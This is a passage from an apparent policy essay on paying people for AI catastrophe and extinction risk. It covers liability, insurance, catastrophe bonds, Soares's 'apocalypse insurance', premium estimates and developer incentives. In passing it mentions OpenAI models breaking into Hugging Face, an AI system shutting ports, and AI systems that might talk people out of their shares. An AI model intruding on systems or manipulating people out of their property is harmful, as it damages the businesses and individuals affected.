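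Hanson also wants strict liability and compulsory insurance, so that developers could pay what they owed. He later added that most of the extra money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the direct victims. Under Weil's division, a few victims might collect billions while the girl in Azerbaijan, who faced the same risk of extinction, received nothing. A diffuse recipient could be a fund for everyone exposed to the risk. Such a fund would come closer to compensating people for risk than a windfall share does, because the developer would pay for danger whether or not it earned a large profit.

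Both proposals would make developers want to hide their near misses. OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders in July, and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after checking its own records. A company that expected to owe hundreds of millions of dollars might investigate less thoroughly. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report severe AI incidents. Extra damages would need a similar rule, with a penalty for not reporting that is larger than the damages avoided.

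### The cover and the law that exist now

Most insurance for AI today comes unintentionally from policies for hacking, professional mistakes and general liability that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that insurers are starting to exclude AI from these policies because their premiums never accounted for it. About 60 percent of business leaders say they have slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors, and more than 90 percent want insurance designed for AI.

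Trout and colleagues believe businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers pooled their data and agreed on standards. Many of them work for insurers, brokers or a company specialising in AI insurance, so they have an interest in the market growing. Even so, they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that spread from a failure at an upstream model provider. They suggest covering the largest disasters through a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government guarantees.

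Little is publicly known about how much insurance the leading AI developers hold. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay book authors in a copyright settlement, and 0.003 percent of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

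Lawmakers disagree on whether AI developers should owe more or less. California's AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't set an amount owed or require insurance. A 2025 US Senate bill from Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information. Another Senate bill that year, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. American nuclear law caps what operators owe for an accident at the two layers of insurance and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest.

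The European Union never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but a company such as Hugging Face can't.

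### When cover fails

Insurance depends on most customers not claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of a $10 million AI loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and will almost never face more than 20. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a single flaw hits them together, the average loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. Covering that loss takes about 50 times as much in reserve as covering 20 independent claims. More than 80 percent of business deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, so the second case is closer to the truth.

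The payer can also fail in the disaster it insured against. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. They note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction and grounded aircraft. A bond's reserve would survive such a disaster best if it were held in safe assets rather than AI shares, but it is also the smallest source of money. A government can promise far more, but its tax revenue would be falling as the claims arrived.

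Proving the cause was easy at Hugging Face because OpenAI named itself. The broker would have to show which system shut the ports, and that its developer was responsible rather than the port operator or a hacker who had misused the system. Even then she might lose, because courts in many countries don't award damages to a business that only lost income when somebody else's property stopped working. Thousands of firms like hers could prove the cause and still have no claim. A fund with a measured trigger could pay her anyway if its terms covered lost income.

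She is also in Turkey, and the developer may be in California. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes the resulting disputes over which courts can hear a case, which country's law applies and how much compensation is normal. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but never did. People in countries with weak courts or few insurers would find it even harder to get compensation, and a backstop funded by American taxpayers might not cover them.

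Vaccine programmes have dealt with part of this problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, COVAX offered compensation for serious vaccine injuries in 92 poorer countries, without requiring the injured to prove fault, and funded it with a small levy on doses. A levy on AI use could fund a similar scheme, and the girl in Azerbaijan could then claim without hiring a lawyer in San Francisco. Doctors or officials would still have to be able to link her injury to AI.

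None of these arrangements could compensate anyone after extinction. Trout acknowledges that governments could not be made to pay damages for it either. The safety rules attached to Reti and Weil's bonds might make extinction less likely, as they hope, but the price of the bonds would barely reflect that risk, because investors have no reason to charge extra for a disaster that would kill them too. Trout's fees and Weil's punitive damages could make a developer pay for the risk of extinction, because they are collected beforehand, but the money would benefit the people at risk only if it reached them or made them safer while they were still alive.

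## Paying people before the outcome is known

In 2023, Nate Soares proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which an AI developer would pay each person directly for the risk of extinction it imposes on them.

Soares starts from ordinary liability. If your neighbour's factory fills the air with lead dust, the neighbour should pay for the damage, and if the damage could exceed what he owns, he should have to carry insurance. Otherwise the neighbour keeps the profit if his gamble works and other people bear the losses if it doesn't, which Soares calls "theft with extra steps".

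Ordinary insurance does nothing to prevent extinction. Suppose the law requires Alice to insure against destroying the world. Any insurer would gladly sell her a quadrillion-dollar policy for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to claim on it. She would have obeyed the law but have no more reason to be careful than before. Soares would instead have her pay the people she puts at risk before she starts, enough that they would rather take the money and the risk than have neither. He compares this to aircraft, which put the people below them in very slight danger. An airline could in principle pay each of those people a very small sum, which would also give it a reason to fly safer planes.

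The critic who objected that a payment in advance isn't insurance had a point, and not only about the name. An insurer that sets its price too low loses money when claims arrive, so it has a reason to get the price right, but whoever set Alice's premium too low would lose nothing.

### What the premium would be

A commenter on Soares's essay estimated how much developers would pay. The commenter assumed a 0.38 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100, the median estimate of the superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in a tournament on extinction risks, and valued the world at 20 years of its output. Output was about $105 trillion a year at the time, so the world came to $2.1 quadrillion, and 0.38 percent of that is about $8 trillion. In 77 equal yearly instalments up to 2100, developers would pay about $100 billion a year.

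A payment of $100 billion a year, divided among 8.3 billion people, is about $12 each. Alphabet could pay all of it out of its profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not.

The commenter called this a vast underestimate, because it counts what the world produces and gives no value to life. Governments put a value on small risks of death when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), analysts now use $14.2 million per life. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) gives average values per life for countries at four income levels. The table applies each value to a 0.38 percent risk.

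| How a life is valued | Value | Price of a 0.38 percent risk | Per year over 77 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | $107,000 | $407 | $5 |
| 20 years of world output per person | $253,000 | $961 | $12 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | $420,000 | $1,596 | $21 |
| Upper-middle-income countries | $1.2 million | $4,560 | $59 |
| High-income countries | $6.4 million | $24,320 | $316 |
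| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $53,960 | $701 |

An American at the official value should get nearly 60 times the commenter's $12, and the girl in Azerbaijan, an upper-middle-income country, should get about five times that $12. The values are lower in poor countries because people there can afford to spend less on safety. A developer using this table would therefore pay an American more than 130 times as much as someone in the poorest countries for the same danger. Paying everyone the American amount would cost about $5.8 trillion a year, nearly 5 percent of world output. Even that may be too low, because these values come largely from what people give up to avoid a danger, and the shoppers in Greensboro who named a price wanted at least six times as much to accept a new danger.

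Equal instalments also don't match the timing of the risk. The same superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at only 0.03 percent, so more than nine-tenths of the risk they foresee comes later. A woman who is 60 today would collect $12 a year mostly for a danger her grandchildren will face. If the danger is instead concentrated in the next ten years, people would have received only about $120 of the $920 or so due to them by the time it arrived. Charging each year for that year's risk would avoid both problems.

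The estimate also leaves out every disaster short of extinction. *The Extinction Tournament* defines extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000, so a disaster that killed 99.9 percent of people and left eight million alive would add nothing to the premium. The experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Survivors of such an event would need the pre-funded cover described in the previous section, but $12 a year would buy very little of it.

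### Nobody agrees on the probability

The size of the payment and its cost to developers both depend on the 0.38 percent risk estimate. AI specialists in the same tournament gave a median of 3 percent, which would raise the payment to about $95 a year. *The Extinction Tournament* gives its writer's earlier estimate of the risk from AI as 33 percent, which would raise the payment to more than $1,000 a year and cost developers about 7 percent of world output.

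One of Soares's critics argued that no probability could be the right one even in principle, because degrees of belief differ from person to person and there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Another critic worried about who would choose the number. Officials would be charging people for harm those people hadn't caused yet, and could use the same power against any activity they disliked.

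Soares had suggested large prediction markets as a way to measure the risk, and he admitted there were "big questions" about how to assess it. He told his critics that he wasn't proposing a policy. He was claiming that imposing a risk you can't cover is an indirect form of theft, and that something has gone wrong if society lets developers do it. On this view, developers owe people compensation even if no one can calculate the exact amount, which seems fair. Courts often have to guess what an injured person would have earned over the next 30 years, and they still award compensation when the guess is difficult.

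Ordinary prediction markets won't work for the risk of human extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless to its holder, so its price would stay near zero even if every trader thought the risk was 20 percent.

The commenter who estimated the $100 billion had a different worry. By the same arithmetic, anyone whose work had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, which seemed absurd to the commenter. But over 77 years, that comes to about one cent for each person alive. The total looks large only because so many people share the risk. Delivering the cent would cost far more than a cent, and Soares accepts that some risks aren't worth billing for. Even with a payment of $12 a year, delivery costs might use up much of the money sent to a village without banks.

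### People who would refuse

Another commenter would take a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million today, but would turn down the same risk at any price if already worth $50 million. One rich person could therefore stop a developer that has to satisfy everybody.

On the cautious curve that Jones uses, 7 − 1/c, an average American would need about 2.3 percent more to spend each year for life, or roughly $940, to make up for a 0.38 percent risk. But someone who consumes more than about $1.5 million a year is so close to the curve's ceiling of 7 that no sum would make up for even that risk.

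Soares can accept this result because he thinks a developer that can't pay everyone enough should stop. He favours a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by governments, until people understand the technology better. Anyone who wants development to continue has to let officials set the payment and impose it on people who refuse, much as householders can't veto flights over their homes. Those people would receive money for a risk they never agreed to take, and they would consider the amount too low.

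### A larger slice of the future

Soares would let a developer pay part of its premium out of the value its technology creates. A critic pointed out that this could let a developer meet its premium with a promise. Suppose OpenAI plans to build superintelligence, keep 10 percent of the universe and give humanity the other 90. When its $100 billion premium falls due, it offers humanity 91 percent instead. The extra one percent is worth far more than the premium, so on paper OpenAI has overpaid, but nobody has received anything and the company carries on as before. Forbidding such offers, however, might stop a project with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of making it wonderful.

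The extra 1 percent is a larger windfall share, because it arrives only if AI succeeds. Even then, giving it up would hardly hurt OpenAI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that an owner of 1,000 galaxies and an owner of ten solar systems could both satisfy most personal wants many times over. A developer therefore has no practical reason to be more careful just to keep 10 percent of the universe instead of 9.

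Soares acknowledged part of the problem, noting two complications. The universe isn't the developer's to give away, and the developer may deserve credit only for benefits that nobody else would have delivered. If a safer rival would have built the same technology two years later, the first developer could offer only the value of having it two years sooner.

These limits would make the offer smaller, but it would still be a promise. To pay the girl in Azerbaijan before the outcome is known, someone has to spend money now and risk not getting it back.

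### Cash now, repaid if the world survives

Two people have already done this on a very small scale. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the fear of extinction from AI is fanciful, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who expects AI to cause extinction. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

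Doubling money over 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year, so Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, treats the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation will stay below that level. For Yudkowsky it is a loan at 5.5 percent that he never repays if he is right. If he could otherwise earn 2 percent above inflation, his $100 would be worth about $129 by 2030, so the bet favours him if he thinks the chance of extinction by then is above about 35 percent. Unlike the worthless ticket, the bet can benefit both sides, and its terms are some evidence of what they believe.

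*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The bet has less than four years to run, so to break even Colburn needs to believe there is about a 46 percent chance that the world will end first. Still, bets of a few hundred dollars between people who partly want to make a point are a poor way to measure a worldwide risk.

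Caplan asks why people who expect extinction don't borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. Some may be unable to borrow that much, because banks usually want security for a large loan. Others may not want to, since a person who thinks extinction is 50 percent likely also expects a 50 percent chance of having to repay the debt.

The broker in Izmir has a similar problem. If a disaster closed the ports and ruined her business, there would still be people on the Earth's surface, so under Caplan's terms she would owe double what she had received, just when she could least afford it.

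A lender can give the broker the money today, and the developer repays the lender if AI succeeds. The broker keeps the money whether or not AI succeeds, and owes nothing.

### Borrowing against success

Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion this way, enough for one year of $12 payments. Its lenders would want $200 billion back in ten years if the loan were completely safe. They will want more for this loan because the developer won't repay them after a survivable disaster. The table uses the probabilities from the broker's worked example, then varies them.

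| | Success of either kind | Survivable disaster | Extinction | Repayment the developer must promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 85 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | $224 billion |
| More risk of survivable disaster | 75 percent | 20 percent | 5 percent | $253 billion |
| More risk of extinction | 75 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent | $227 billion |

Raising the probability of a survivable disaster by ten percentage points adds $29 billion to the bill, while the same increase for extinction adds only $3 billion. Like buyers of catastrophe bonds, lenders have little reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction. They can finance the premium, but they won't set it correctly, so someone else has to estimate the risk of extinction and charge for it.

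How much a developer can pay people today also depends on what investors think its future success will be worth. If Anthropic is worth as much as $2 trillion, selling the whole company would raise enough for a one-time payment of about $241 to each person alive. That would fund the commenter's $12 for 20 years, but it is about a nineteenth of the $4,560 cost of the 0.38 percent risk in an upper-middle-income country. A developer's promises can be worth more than its sale price only if investors are undervaluing its future, and in that case it can't yet borrow the difference.

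### Shares that people can sell

Instead of borrowing, a developer could give everyone shares and let them find their own buyers. A single holder can gain from this, as the factory's neighbours could by selling their profit shares. If the broker sells her universal windfall share for its expected value of $5,000, she in effect gets the upfront payment, which is worth slightly more to her than the share. If buyers offer less than about $4,800, she is better off keeping it.

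Selling her share matters much more if a disaster would leave her with $10,000 instead of $40,000. She should then accept any price above about $3,200, and spending the full $5,000 on fairly priced catastrophe cover would nearly triple her gain. Selling the share and buying cover replaces a payout on success with a payout in a disaster, which is possible because somebody richer has agreed to carry the risk.

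Not everyone can sell at once, because each seller needs a buyer who will still hold the share when a disaster comes. Shares worth $5,000 for every person alive would total about $41.5 trillion, more than a third of the world's yearly output. As more people tried to sell, the price would fall until enough of them preferred to keep their shares. The poorest would probably sell first and get the least, given how heavily the Indian households discounted money they would receive a month later. Trading also only changes who bears the loss. After a disaster that shuts the ports, there would be no more food or fuel than if nobody had traded. Shares in a fund the size of Anthropic's pledge would be far easier to sell, but they would be worth only $12 per person.

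People could also lose their shares too easily. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter suggested giving every living person a tradeable claim on a small piece of the universe. Another replied that AI systems would talk people out of their claims, for example with convincing offers to buy back their stock. The first answered that the law could treat this as a kind of theft, and that people who care less about the distant future may reasonably sell to those who care more. A ten-year ban on selling would protect people from bad bargains, but it would also stop the broker from getting any money before the outcome is known.

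### Letting anyone invest

In a 2025 paper, Bostrom proposes a system he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. In his example, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes, and the widest group of buyers gets the one-vote shares. The example also bars any foreign country from owning more than perhaps 20 percent.

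He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96.

Someone with no savings owns nothing in either case. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Buying shares doesn't compensate even those who can afford them. If the broker pays $5,000 for shares worth $5,000, she has changed the form of her savings, but nobody has paid her for the danger.

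Open investment could still make upfront payment easier, because it creates a market in which people could sell donated shares. Buyers would pay less if they feared that a government would seize the company once it became enormously profitable. To reduce this risk, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres spread over several countries, and cryptographic keys that would let a group of countries jointly shut those centres down if a government broke its promises. The more convincing these protections are, the more recipients could get for their shares today. But the protections also make it harder for a government to tax a windfall heavily later, which would hurt people who had already sold their shares and might have benefited from the tax.

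In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that the plan would legitimise huge rewards for founders and early investors who had increased the risk to everyone. Bostrom replied that governments should be slow to confiscate what people earned under existing rules, though they could add higher tax rates, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. For people who bear the risk and own no shares, such a tax would be another source of payment that depends on AI succeeding.

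### What each payment does to the developer

The form of payment also affects how careful the developer is. Suppose a developer will earn $1 trillion if its AI works and nothing if it causes a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. It can build the system quickly, with a 2 percent chance of disaster, or spend an extra $30 billion to build it carefully, with a 1 percent chance. The three schemes below each cost the developer about $200 billion on average if it builds quickly.

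| Scheme | What the developer pays if disaster follows | What it gains from being careful, before the $30 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Windfall share of 20 percent | Nothing | $8 billion |
| Fixed upfront payment of $200 billion | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| Upfront charge equal to the expected harm | $200 billion | $110 billion |

Only the last scheme, the charge based on risk, makes the careful route worthwhile for the developer. Halving the risk halves the charge, which saves $100 billion, and slightly raises the developer's chance of earning its $1 trillion. The windfall share makes the careful route slightly less attractive than it would be with no payment, because it reduces what the developer gains if it succeeds. The fixed payment doesn't affect the choice, because the developer pays the same amount whichever route it takes. People receive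 as much from the fixed payment as they would from the charge on a developer that builds quickly.

An upfront charge therefore has to change with the developer's conduct, for instance through a new risk estimate before each major training run. Developers would then be more tempted to hide near misses, since one discovered shortly before an estimate could add billions to the next payment.

The charge also differs from liability in how it affects a developer too poor to pay for a disaster. Under liability, the developer can ignore the part of the damages it couldn't pay, but it can't begin without paying the charge in advance. In the example, a firm that could raise only $120 billion could afford the careful route's $100 billion charge but not the quick route's $200 billion charge.

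If the developer borrows to pay the charge and repays its lenders only if it succeeds, it bears the cost only when it is rich. It still has a reason to be careful, because a greater risk means a bigger charge and so a bigger loan. Offering a larger share of future profits gives it that reason only if the size of the share depends on the risk, and even then the people exposed to the risk have to wait for the money.
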